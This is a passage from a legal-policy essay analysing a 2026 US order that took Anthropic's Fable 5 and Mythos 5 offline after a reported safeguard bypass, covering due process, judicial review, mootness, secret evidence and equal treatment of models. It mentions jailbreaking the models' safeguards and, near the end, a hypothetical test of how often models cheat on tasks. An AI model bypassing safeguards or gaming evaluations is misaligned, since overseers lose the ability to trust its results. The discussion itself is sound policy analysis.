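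The risk of a mistake is harder to judge. Anthropic would say that its dispute with the government was about facts that engineers could check, such as whether other models found the same vulnerabilities. A written summary of Amazon's findings would have let it check those facts before the order. The government would cite *Barchi*, where an official's untested statement was enough for a temporary suspension, and argue that Amazon's researchers were at least as reliable as a horse-racing laboratory. Officials could add that more time would have settled little, since both sides agreed that the bypass worked but disagreed about what it might lead to.

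Anthropic has the stronger argument here. In *Barchi*, a positive test alone let the state presume that the trainer was at fault. A jailbreak alone does not support a similar presumption of an emergency, because every developer's models have jailbreaks, and the case for an emergency depends on how much this one adds to what attackers can already do.

The government's interest is the strongest part of its case. If the flaw did enable a serious cyber weapon, every hour the model stayed online mattered. Officials had a better reason for haste than the Pentagon had in *Hesai*, because they were responding to continuing use of the model and not to a vague fear of evasion. But advance notice would not have helped anyone evade the government's action. Anthropic already knew that officials were worried, and attackers would have learned nothing from a private email to its engineers.

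By either side's account of that Friday, officials had at least four hours before the letter to send Amazon's report to Anthropic, which also makes the missing evidence harder to excuse. Some of the material may have been classified, but the report evidently wasn't, since Anthropic later showed it to an outside expert.

A court would probably not have required a formal hearing before the order. It might well have required officials to send Anthropic the unclassified evidence on Friday afternoon and give it a few hours to answer in writing, which would have delayed the order by an evening at most. A judge who believed an attack was imminent might not have required even that.

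The government would have a much harder time justifying the lack of notice and a hearing in the days that followed. With both models offline, the danger of further misuse had largely passed, and the government no longer had a reason to withhold its evidence from the company or put off a hearing. It could argue that its almost daily meetings with Anthropic's staff amounted to a hearing. *Ralls* makes that doubtful unless officials had shared their concerns in enough detail for the company to answer them. A negotiation, unlike a hearing, also doesn't end with a decision if the two sides disagree. And a hearing officer could not have demanded computing power or early access to future models as proof that Anthropic had fixed a flaw.

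## Whether courts can test the government's reasons

A hearing lets a company answer the government's reasons, but that is worth little if nobody can reject a bad reason. American judges have a well-developed test for the reasons behind agency decisions, but Congress exempted export controls from it. An order that lasts 18 days may also be over before a judge can apply any test.

### What agencies have to explain

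In 1977 the Transportation Department required carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. Four years later, under a new president, its road safety agency cancelled the rule. The agency said carmakers planned to use automatic belts in almost every car, and drivers could detach most of these belts and leave them off. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the cancellation was arbitrary. The agency could have addressed the problem of detachable belts by requiring airbags, but it never discussed that option. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant evidence and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice.

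A judge applying *State Farm* to the June order would look for the same kind of gap in the government's reasoning. The reported flaw was in Fable 5's safeguards, so the Commerce Department would have to explain why it also restricted Mythos 5 and say whether it had considered restricting only the models' help with hacking.

The Court was more demanding in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), which applied the Clean Air Act's version of the test. The EPA had written a single plan to reduce ozone-forming pollution from 23 states. Commenters warned that its reasoning might not hold if some states dropped out, and court orders in other cases eventually removed 12 of them. The EPA had said the plan would still apply to the remaining states but, in the majority's view, had not explained why it would still make sense for them. By five votes to four, the Court suspended the plan while the lawsuit continued. Justice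 Amy Coney Barrett wrote in dissent that the EPA's cost calculations had never depended on the number of states. The first published version of the majority opinion confused nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone, with nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. The Court quickly corrected the error, but it suggests that judges could also make technical mistakes when assessing jailbreaks.

Agencies also can't defend a decision with reasons they add later. In September 2017 the acting head of Homeland Security ended a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. Her memo relied on the attorney general's view that the programme was illegal. A judge found this explanation inadequate, and nine months after the original decision her successor wrote a second memo that added policy reasons. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the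 University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to consider the added reasons. Officials could have made a new decision for the new reasons, but they chose to defend the original one, so they could use only the reasons they gave at the time.

Most of the public explanation for the June order came later, in Sacks's post on X and the report about Chinese access to Mythos. If a company in Anthropic's position sued, the government could rely on either under *Regents* only if the department had based its 12 June decision on it.

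Sometimes the stated reason would justify the decision but isn't the real one. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced in 2018 that the next census would ask about citizenship, and said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support adding the question. It still sent the decision back to the Commerce Department because the voting rights explanation seemed "contrived", and the administration gave up on the question two weeks later.

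Few challengers will repeat that success. Judges normally look only at the agency's own file, and let a challenger search further only after a strong showing of bad faith. The Court also said that officials may have unstated reasons alongside a genuine stated one. Someone who suspects that the June order was really about the Pentagon dispute would therefore have to show that Lutnick's fear of foreign military intelligence was invented, not just that officials were also angry with Anthropic.

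Judges applying this test can uphold a decision they would not have made themselves. They defer most when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", a phrase from a 1983 Supreme Court case about nuclear waste. A prediction about what attackers will do with a jailbreak surely qualifies. An agency that loses can also make the same decision again with a better explanation. If a judge had ruled against Lutnick for giving too little explanation, Lutnick might have reissued the order within days. But he would have had to write down what was wrong with the models, and Anthropic would then have known what to fix.

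### What remains for export controls

None of this applies directly to an is-informed letter, because ECRA exempts such letters from APA review. A company can still argue that the department acted *ultra vires*, or plainly beyond its powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, explained how narrow that claim is.

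Changji runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, in western China. In 2020 the Commerce Department concluded that the mill used forced labour and put Changji on the Entity List, which cuts foreign companies off from most American exports. Changji denied using forced labour. It also argued that the department had no power to list anyone for human rights abuses, since ECRA's instruction to keep a list refers to threats such as weapons, terrorism and attacks on infrastructure.

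An ordinary reader of the statute might find that argument quite good, but Katsas applied a stricter test than which reading was best. A company bringing this kind of claim has to show that the department broke a "clear and mandatory" limit in the statute. The department won because ECRA also has a catch-all clause that lets the Secretary take other actions needed to carry out the law, and the law's stated aims include protecting human rights. Katsas added that courts owe the executive extra deference on national security, and compared the company's claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of a football game.

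Two years later, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in ordinary cases. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), it repeated the comparison of *ultra vires* claims to a Hail Mary pass and kept those claims narrow.

Changji had also complained that the department gave no specific facts to support the listing. Katsas refused to consider this complaint because assessing the explanation or the evidence would amount to the APA review that Congress had ruled out. The same reasoning would defeat arguments that Lutnick's letter explained too little or that other models could find the same vulnerabilities.

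Katsas also doubted that a company can bring an *ultra vires* claim over an agency's violation of its own regulations. This is a serious problem for critics of the June order, because a court might agree with all their best arguments and still rule for the government. Those arguments, about what counts as a "release" and whether a rule on military intelligence can cover every foreigner, rely on the department's regulations more than on the statute.

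The most promising argument left is that Lutnick skipped the interagency and public notice process that ECRA requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. The power to impose interim controls covers technologies identified through that process, so skipping it looks like an error that could still matter. Even if this argument succeeded, the government could rely instead on the military intelligence rule, which has no such requirement.

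Companies can still bring constitutional claims. A due process claim can get a company the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply, but it doesn't let a judge decide whether the department's explanation was good enough. A claim that officials punished a company for its speech is more powerful, because the judge has to decide what their real motive was. This lets the judge consider pretext even when the APA doesn't apply. Judge Lin's findings about the Pentagon's motives supported a speech claim of this kind. But a start-up that has never criticised the government could receive an equally baseless order and have no speech claim.

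### The customer that sued

The only known lawsuit against the June order came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that sells tools to help lawyers draft documents and manage cases, built its platform on Anthropic's models. Lutnick's order covered its software developers in Canada. The company sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after the letter, and said it would ask for an injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

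According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed that the order exceeded ECRA, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the APA. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Legion emphasised in its complaint that Anthropic had acted only under threat of penalties. It needed to establish this because a customer usually can't sue the government over a choice its supplier made freely.

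The APA claim would have faced ECRA's exemption. According to the Harvard Law Review, the emergency powers claim relied on a ban on controlling "informational materials", which Legion said included Fable. But Lutnick had not cited the emergency powers statute, so winning that point would not have undone his order. Legion would probably have needed the *ultra vires* argument.

Legion's case for urgency was stronger, because nobody would have compensated it for the lost weeks even if it had won. It told the court that the harm was "existential" because frontier AI moves so fast that it could never catch up, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). However, Legion had an incentive to exaggerate, and it could still use Anthropic's other models.

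Lutnick withdrew the order seven days after Legion sued. Legion dropped the case once it had its access back, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can switch off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", but no judge ruled on that question.

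### When an order ends before the case does

Federal courts decide only live disputes. Once the government withdraws an order, a judge usually has nothing left to block, and the case is moot. This rule keeps courts from issuing advisory opinions on past orders, but it also lets officials avoid a ruling by withdrawing an order before they lose.

A defendant who stops doing something only after being sued can end the case on that ground only by showing that it can't reasonably be expected to start again. The Supreme Court applied that rule to national security in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that FBI agents had put him on the No Fly List and offered to remove him if he became an informant on his mosque in Portland, Oregon. He refused and later sued. The government took him off the list in 2016 without explaining why, and argued that his case was over. An official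 declared that Fikre would not go back on the list "based on the currently available information".

The justices unanimously decided that the government's declaration wasn't enough to end the dispute, because it left the government free to list Fikre again if he did the same things in future, such as attending a particular mosque. Lutnick gave Anthropic even less assurance, since he had reserved the power to restore the controls. If Legion had continued its case, it could have argued that the dispute was still live. The government would have replied that Anthropic had fixed the flaw, so a second order would rest on different facts.

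Judges can also hear a dispute that has ended if it is likely to happen again to the same party and disputes of its kind always end before a court can decide them. The Supreme Court relied on this exception in *Sloan*, the 1978 case about ten-day suspensions of stock trading, and in 2016 it treated even two years as too short for a court to decide. An 18-day order is easily short enough, but Legion would have found it harder to show that it was likely to lose access again.

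Challengers don't always get this far. In 2007, while a weapons manufacturer's appeal was under way, the State Department told the company that it would stop automatically refusing its export applications. The D.C. Circuit then dismissed the appeal as moot in *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007) and set aside the lower court's judgment, leaving neither side with a useful ruling. That decision came 17 years before *Fikre*, and a court might be more reluctant to dismiss such a case now.

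A company that defeats a mootness argument wins only the right to continue its lawsuit. Fikre waited eight years after the government took him off the list to learn that he could keep suing. Few start-ups would pay lawyers for that long over an order that no longer affects them. Anthropic could afford to, but it had just promised to work closely with the department it would have been suing.

### Five wind farms and a classified report

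Officials can also tell a court that their reasons are secret. On 22 December 2025 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, part of the Interior Department, suspended work for 90 days on five wind farms off the East Coast. It cited new classified information from the Pentagon and refused to give the developers any details, according to Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in U.S. Courts* (2026). All five developers sued. The bureau told the judges that they should not second-guess classified assessments so early in a case, but the developers all won preliminary rulings that let them resume work.

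| Wind farm | Judge | Date of ruling | Days after the order | What the judge emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolution Wind | Royce Lamberth | 12 January 2026 | 21 | The new information did not explain a complete stop |
| Empire Wind | Carl Nichols | 15 January | 24 | Irreparable harm to the project |
| Coastal Virginia | Jamar Walker | 16 January | 25 | Too little reasoning for the freeze |
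| Vineyard Wind | Brian Murphy | 27 January | 36 | No explanation of why the danger was suddenly new |
| Sunrise Wind | Royce Lamberth | 2 February | 42 | Irreparable harm from 90 idle days |

The judges asked whether the order matched the government's secret concern, much as the Supreme Court had done in its seatbelt case, so they did not need to decide whether wind turbines threaten national security. As Jones Day explains, the government was worried about operating turbines, yet it stopped construction and let finished turbines keep running. It also did not explain why its new information justified abandoning agreements it had reached with the developers after years of consultation, or why work couldn't continue while officials addressed the problem.

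Lamberth had read the classified material. The National Law Review quotes his conclusion that "purportedly new classified information" did not sufficiently explain stopping all work. He added that the stated reason "may be pretextual" and pointed to recent comments by Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, according to The New Bedford Light's *Federal judge allows Revolution Wind to resume construction off R.I. coast*. The bureau had also cited national security when it stopped the same project in August 2025, and Lamberth had blocked that order a month later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Revolution Wind, LLC v. Burgum*.

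These results are unlikely to reflect the judges' politics alone, since President Reagan appointed Lamberth and President Trump appointed Nichols. But the judges decided only that the developers would probably win, and no appeals court has reviewed their reasoning. Burgum said in February that the government would "absolutely" appeal, but it let every deadline pass, the last in April, according to Ocean Energy Resources' *5 OWFs move ahead after Trump admin misses appeal deadline* (2026). This may not mean that the government expected to lose, since a Democratic senator had threatened to pause negotiations on energy permits if it appealed, according to Storrow and Brugger's *Permitting talks live on as DOJ declines to appeal ruling* (2026).

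The wind developers had two advantages over an AI company that receives an is-informed letter. Courts could review the bureau's decisions under the APA, and they could compare the government's new reasons with its earlier approvals. Fable 5, by contrast, had been public for only three days when Lutnick acted.

The developers also had more time. Revolution Wind asked for an injunction on 2 January and got one ten days later, which is quick for a case involving classified evidence. At the same speed, Legion would have received a ruling on 3 July, three days after Lutnick withdrew the order. If Anthropic had sued on Monday 15 June, it could have had a ruling by 25 June.

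### Why the government won the TikTok case

The Supreme Court deferred to the government much more in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would effectively ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it by 19 January 2025. TikTok argued that the law violated free speech. The justices unanimously upheld the law only a week after hearing the case.

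In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court accepted the government's concern that China could use TikTok to collect data about the app's 170 million American users. The government did not have to prove that China had already done this. The Court thought the concern was a reasonable inference from the evidence, and said it owed "substantial respect" to informed predictions about national security. This reasoning would help the government defend an order against an AI model, because officials could argue that they need not wait for a foreign spy to use the model.

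But the TikTok ruling offers much less support for secret reasons. The government had submitted classified evidence that TikTok and its lawyers could not see, and the Court decided the case without it. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad of this, because secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns". Congress itself had also decided to restrict TikTok, in a public law, after officials had spent years discussing possible safeguards with the company.

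The judges in both disputes seem to have cared a lot about what the government would say publicly. In the TikTok case, the government described the danger in public, and the Court trusted its prediction. The bureau told the wind developers only that a danger existed, and five rulings went against it. Six decisions are a small sample, and courts defer more to Congress than to a bureau. Still, an agency defending its action in court would be wise to declassify as much of its explanation as it safely can.

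### How a court can use secret evidence

Judges have three main ways of handling evidence that the government won't make public. The simplest is to read it in private, as Lamberth did. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation of two Saudi pilots' licences after reading classified evidence that the pilots never saw.

Having a judge read the secret evidence at least stops officials from bluffing about what it contains. In 1953, in *United States v. Reynolds*, the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold a report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in it. No judge read the report, because the Air Force said it concerned secret equipment. The report became public decades later and was mostly about poor maintenance and mistakes by the crew.

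A judge who reviews classified evidence alone gets only the government's account of what it means. Suppose the evidence is a classified report that a model found a serious flaw in some banking software. The most important fact might be that three other public models can find it too, but the judge would not know this unless the report included it. The judge could appoint a technical expert, but the expert would need a security clearance and time to run tests.

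The government can give the company an unclassified summary of classified evidence. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit ruled that officials should have considered doing so before using classified evidence to keep an Oregon charity's money frozen. The charity lost on that point anyway, because the judges thought a summary would not have changed the result.

A summary is useful only if it is specific enough for the developer to answer. If officials say that a tester bypassed a particular safeguard and got working attack code for a known vulnerability, the developer's engineers can repeat the test the same day. They have nothing to test if officials cite only a "national security threat", which is what an Anthropic source says the company heard in June. Because officials write the summary, a court has to be willing to return a vague one and require more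 detail.

The remaining option is to show the evidence to lawyers or experts who hold security clearances. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay can read much of the secret evidence this way, but they can't discuss it with their clients. That restriction would be a serious handicap in an AI case because the engineers are the people who understand the model. A company with cleared engineers could avoid this problem. The Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, so the company may have had some. A start-up probably wouldn't have any, and a new clearance can take months.

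A clearance also doesn't guarantee access. Revolution Wind had cleared experts, but its lawyer told Lamberth that the government had shown them nothing further and had not provided an unclassified summary, according to Michigan Public (2026). In the Virginia case, Judge Walker ordered the government to tell him by 31 December whether it would share the classified material with the developer's representatives, and to give him the material by 9 January (The Maritime Executive, *Judge Delays Dominion's Offshore Wind Suit Awaiting U.S. Data*). Asking early was sensible, but judges are reluctant to force the executive to share secrets, because the Supreme Court has treated access to them as largely the president's decision.

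Amazon's report evidently wasn't classified, so it would have needed none of these methods. The reported Chinese access to Mythos is different, because officials might have learned of it from an intercepted message or an informant. Even so, they could have given Anthropic a range of dates and the type of customer they suspected without saying how they knew. The company could then have searched its own records, and a judge could have compared the results with the government's secret file.

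## When two AI models must be treated alike

Anthropic can make its best-known objection to the June order without secret evidence. The company said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could already do what had alarmed the government, yet officials took no action against GPT-5.5. American courts have long required agencies to explain such differences in treatment, though they also let an agency pursue one company before its competitors. Under either rule, someone has to decide when two cases are alike, which is much harder for AI models than for radio stations or stockyards.

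### Rigged quiz shows and a late form

In 1964 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refused to renew the licence of WGMA, a radio station in Hollywood, Florida. Its owners had produced television quiz shows in which some contestants secretly got help with the answers. NBC had broadcast the shows and owned them for a time. An FCC hearing examiner found that the network had ignored the evidence of cheating until the public began to object. A week after refusing to reconsider WGMA's case, the FCC renewed several of NBC's licences without mentioning the quiz shows.

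In *Melody Music, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1965), the D.C. Circuit sent WGMA's case back to the FCC to explain why it had treated NBC differently. The court did not say that the station deserved its licence. The FCC had to show why any factual differences mattered to the purposes of the communications statute, not just list them. Under that rule, if the Commerce Department defended the June order on the ground that Fable 5 was newer than GPT-5.5, it would also have to explain why a newer model was more likely to help foreign military intelligence.

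The same court applied the rule to late corrections of fee data in *Westar Energy, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2007). The commission charges power companies a fee based on how much electricity they transmit. It let one company correct its 2001 figures two months after the deadline, but refused Westar, which had made similar errors and filed its correction almost a year late. The commission gave four reasons. Three of them, such as the need for certainty about bills, applied to both companies, so they could not explain why it had refused only one. The judges found "not a shred of evidence" for the fourth, that the commission's own auditors had delayed the other company.

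Most of what officials said about Fable 5 in June would fail this test, because a warning that a model can help hackers also applies to GPT-5.5. One anonymous official did give a reason that distinguishes the two models, telling Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The department would still have needed evidence for that claim in its own file.

An agency usually wins if it can point to a relevant difference between the parties it treated differently. The energy commission had let independent grid operators use a fast-track procedure for connecting new power plants, but refused a nearly identical request from a Colorado company that owned power plants. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal, because an operator with its own plants has a reason to favour them. The department could similarly defend treating a developer that checks its customers' identities differently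 from one that doesn't.

A company that wins such a case may still not get the result it wants. Westar and WGMA each got a new decision, which wasn't guaranteed to be favourable, and an agency can cure unequal treatment by restricting the competitor too. If Anthropic had proved that GPT-5.5 was just as dangerous, officials could have responded by switching off GPT-5.5.

### Acting against one company first

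The Federal Trade Commission ordered two companies, Moog Industries and C. E. Niehoff, to stop illegal price discrimination. Both wanted the orders delayed until their competitors faced the same restrictions, and Niehoff said it would otherwise go out of business. In *Moog Industries, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958), the Supreme Court left the timing to the commission, which knew the industry and had to decide how to spend a limited budget. Judges could intervene only for "a patent abuse of discretion".

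The Court gave agencies similar freedom to decide how severe a penalty should be in *Butz v. Glover Livestock Commission Co.* (1973). A stockyard had repeatedly recorded cattle at less than their true weight and underpaid the sellers. The Agriculture Department suspended the stockyard's registration for 20 days. A lower court cancelled the suspension, partly because it thought the department suspended only intentional and flagrant offenders. The Supreme Court restored the suspension and held that "mere unevenness" in applying a penalty did not make it unlawful. Justice Potter Stewart dissented, arguing that the lower court had simply applied the principle that like cases are to be treated alike.

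These rulings make sense in an emergency. If officials had to find every comparable model before stopping one, the most dangerous model would stay online while they looked. The government could answer a 12 June complaint by saying that it had started with Fable 5 and would examine the others next. That answer becomes less convincing with each week the government doesn't examine them, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict them.

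But all three companies had broken the law. A stockyard that cheats farmers is guilty no matter how many other stockyards do the same. Before the June order, nobody had found that Anthropic had broken any law. The order depended on a prediction that leaving Fable 5 online would help an adversary, and that prediction is weaker if the adversary can get the same help from GPT-5.5. The comparison therefore affects whether the government had a reason to act at all, not just which company it should have dealt with first, which makes *Westar* seem a better guide to the order than *Moog*.

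Whether two models are alike may not matter, because ECRA exempts "is informed" letters from the kind of review that Westar obtained. A company that receives one would have to rely on the Constitution instead.

### A class of one

Grace Olech and her husband asked the village of Willowbrook, Illinois, to connect their home to the water supply. The village demanded the right to use a 33-foot strip of their land, although it asked other owners for only 15 feet. The Olechs had earlier won an unrelated lawsuit against the village. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court allowed her to sue as a "class of one", meaning someone officials have singled out even though she belongs to no disfavoured group. Such a person must show that officials intentionally treated her differently from others in a similar situation and had no rational basis for doing so. The case concerned a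 local government, but courts apply the same principle to federal officials through the Fifth Amendment.

The Court narrowed the idea in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008). A jury had found that Anup Engquist lost her state job for arbitrary or vindictive reasons. The Court rejected her class-of-one claim because decisions about employees involve many individual judgements. Chief Justice John Roberts compared them to the choice of a traffic officer who can't stop every speeding driver. A driver who gets a ticket has no constitutional complaint that others weren't stopped, unless the officer chose by race or sex. In Olech's case, by contrast, the village had a clear 15-foot standard and had plainly departed from it.

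The government had published no threshold for AI models comparable to the 15 feet. If a company complained of unequal treatment, officials would therefore answer that they had made an individual judgement about a complicated risk. The company would have a much better case if they had published a threshold and then ignored it for a rival, so the doctrine gives officials a reason to keep their standard vague.

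Companies also have trouble finding a close enough comparison. Banker & Tradesman's *From Unfair to Unconstitutional* describes hundreds of class-of-one lawsuits by permit applicants. The results were mixed, largely because lower courts have demanded strict proof that the other applicants were "similarly situated". Direct evidence of ill will is also rare in the public record. Anthropic has some from its dispute with the Pentagon, but it has also given the government a rational basis for the order. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards.

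### The European test

EU law starts from the broader principle that authorities must not treat comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without an objective justification (Muir, 2019, *The Essence of the Fundamental Right to Equal Treatment*).

The steel company Arcelor relied on this principle to challenge the EU's emissions trading scheme, which covered steelworks but left out chemical plants and producers of metals such as aluminium. In *Société Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine and Others v Premier ministre* (2008), the European Court of Justice agreed that the industries were comparable, because they all emit greenhouse gases, which the scheme was meant to reduce. But it upheld the scheme because including about 34,000 chemical plants would have made a new system very hard to run, and because the steel industry directly emitted more than ten times as much carbon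 dioxide as the other metal producers.

EU law therefore also allows regulators to start with part of an industry. The main difference is that the EU institutions had to show the Court why they had started with that part, whereas an American class-of-one claimant has to rule out every rational explanation. If the European Commission recalled one AI model and left a comparable one on the market, it would have to justify the difference with figures like those for steel.

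The rule against treating different situations alike would also have helped Anthropic. Lutnick put the same restrictions on Fable 5, which had the company's strongest safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer. A European judge could have asked him to justify that without needing to hear about OpenAI.

### When the government changes its mind

An agency can also be inconsistent with its own past decisions. For years the FCC had not punished broadcasters for a single swear word, but in 2004 it changed its policy and then found two live award shows on Fox indecent. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency changing its position must ordinarily show that it knows it is doing so and give good reasons, but does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It may have to explain more if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people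 have relied heavily on the old one. Three years later the Court threw out the findings against Fox because the FCC had not warned broadcasters before the shows aired.

The Commerce Department could have met the 2009 standard with a one-page explanation. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind President Biden's controls on AI models because they "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Thirteen months later it imposed a broader control on two models. New hacking abilities might well justify the change, but Lutnick's letter gave no explanation.

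Courts don't always side with companies that say they relied on an old policy. Two makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids accused the Food and Drug Administration of a "regulatory switcheroo", saying it had told them what evidence to submit and then rejected their products for lacking something else. They took the phrase from a lower court, according to Howe's *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*. In 2025, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, the Supreme Court unanimously found the rejections consistent enough with the agency's guidance, which had never firmly committed it to accepting a particular kind of study. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) highlights Justice Samuel Alito's statement in the ruling that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion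 is not a "serious reliance interest".

A developer that expected a hands-off administration to stay hands-off was relying on that sort of belief. Cloud companies have a better argument, because the department said in written opinions that remote use of software was not an export. But vague guidance protected the FDA much as the absence of a threshold protects officials from class-of-one claims. In both cases, inconsistency is harder to prove because the agency has committed itself to less.

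### What makes two models alike

Under *Melody Music*, whether two models must be treated alike depends on the purpose of the power officials are using. There are at least four plausible ways to compare them.

- Their raw capability, meaning what each could do with its safeguards removed.
- The strength of those safeguards, including how much skill it takes to get past them.
- The number of users. A larger audience includes more potential attackers, but it also makes a shutdown more expensive. It matters little if the worry is a foreign intelligence service, which needs only one account.
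- The added risk, meaning how much harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do without it.

These can point in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 attackers try each of two models. Model A is the better hacker and succeeds in 60% of attacks once someone gets past its safeguards, but only one attacker in a hundred manages that. Model B succeeds in 30% of attacks, and one attacker in five gets past its safeguards. Model A then produces six successful attacks and Model B produces 60, so the weaker model is ten times as dangerous. If somebody publishes a jailbreak that removes all of Model A's safeguards, its total rises to 600. An official who looks at today's risk would worry about Model B, and one who expects the safeguards to fail would worry about Model A. (The numbers are invented.)

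Hoefer narrows the choice to two triggers for government control. Under an incremental-risk trigger, the government asks whether a model would let an adversary do materially more than what is already available allows. Under a capability-based trigger, a sensitive capability is enough to justify control, even if other models have it too. Hoefer expects the first to keep controls rare and the second to cover far more models, since nearly every frontier model can do something that officials could call sensitive.

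Under the incremental-risk trigger, a developer can defend its model by arguing that other models can do the same things, but under the capability-based trigger, that shared capability is a reason to restrict the other models too. Anthropic was making an incremental-risk argument in June, which would have been irrelevant to an official who cared only about capability.

The incremental-risk trigger can lead officials to treat identical models differently. If two identical models come out a month apart, the first adds a new danger and the second adds almost nothing, because the first is already available. Officials would therefore restrict only the first developer. If both came out on the same day, each developer could argue that its model added almost nothing because the other was available. The government could avoid this by comparing both models with what was available before either came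 out, but it would have to choose that baseline in advance.

The capability-based trigger is easier to apply because officials can ignore what other models do, and Hoefer thinks agencies will favor it for that reason, whether or not it is the better policy. Testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation have already examined what models can do without their safeguards. In Hoefer's view, the government mainly lacks a published standard for which test results lead to which restrictions.

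### Fable 5 and GPT-5.5

The table shows which facts could have justified stopping Fable 5 and leaving GPT-5.5 online.

| Fact | Under an incremental-risk trigger | Under a capability-based trigger | What the public knew on 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well each model hacks without safeguards | Matters only if users can reach that ability | Decisive, if Fable 5's underlying model is clearly stronger | The company's own claims |
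| What the reported bypass produced | Decisive, if it went beyond what GPT-5.5 gives anyone | Hardly matters | The company's account of a private report |
| How close the safeguards were to failing completely | Very important | Hardly matters | The company's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, with no figures for GPT-5.5 |
| Whether hostile users had access | Important, if they had it to one model and not the other | Hardly matters | Nothing |
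| Where the government drew its line | How much added risk is too much | Which ability, and at what level | Nothing official |

Under an incremental-risk trigger, the published evidence favours Anthropic, which found that GPT-5.5 could match what the bypass had produced. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they were easy enough that even one of its small models could reproduce the attack code. A test that every model passes can show that the bypass gave attackers little extra help, but not that the models are equally capable.

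Under a capability-based trigger, the government has the better argument, provided it draws the line at the level of Mythos. Anthropic agrees that the underlying model is the most capable one available for hacking, although *Behold Mythos!*, a deeplearning.ai article, noted that no independent evaluations of Mythos 5 had been published when it went to press. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were "hardened", perhaps within weeks. That concern is about the ability itself, and patching Fable 5 would not have removed it. The request to OpenAI later that month to limit GPT-5.6, which officials considered "Mythos-like", is consistent with that concern.

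The government's position makes more sense as a combined rule than as a test of capability alone. Under the combined rule, a model at the level of Mythos may stay online only while its safeguards hold. GPT-5.5 would be exempt because it is weaker, and Fable 5 would have become a problem when Amazon found the bypass. If capability were the only test, the jailbreak would be almost irrelevant, because Fable 5 was just as capable on 9 June, when officials let the launch go ahead.

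Officials could defend a combined rule, but they would have to say how badly the safeguards must fail. Since no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, a rule triggered by any bypass would eventually take every model at that level offline. Lutnick can't have been applying a rule that strict on 30 June, when he lifted the controls after the company had blocked one particular technique. Just Security had suggested that the department publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it and how likely other models were to face similar restrictions. With that information, OpenAI could have worked out whether GPT-5.5 was safe from an order, and Anthropic could have argued about the right comparison.

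### Tests that compare models

A shared test could replace some of this guesswork. Suppose an outside company tested three models in the same 25 scenarios and published how often each one cheated on its tasks. The first model never cheated, the second cheated in 4% of runs, and the third cheated in half of them.

Having an outsider run the tests would already improve on what happened in June. The third model's developer would find its result hard to explain away, but the gap between the first two models might mean very little. If every scenario has the same number of runs, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the whole gap.

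A test like this would not have settled the June dispute, because a model that never cheats may still hack very effectively for anyone who gets past its safeguards. It would be more relevant to an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, which addresses models that misbehave on their own. Developers can also train their models on scenarios like those in a well-known test, so a good score may become less informative over time.

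### A limit based on predicting text

Officials could also try a much more general metric, such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For example, they might require stronger safeguards for any model that predicts text better than a set threshold.

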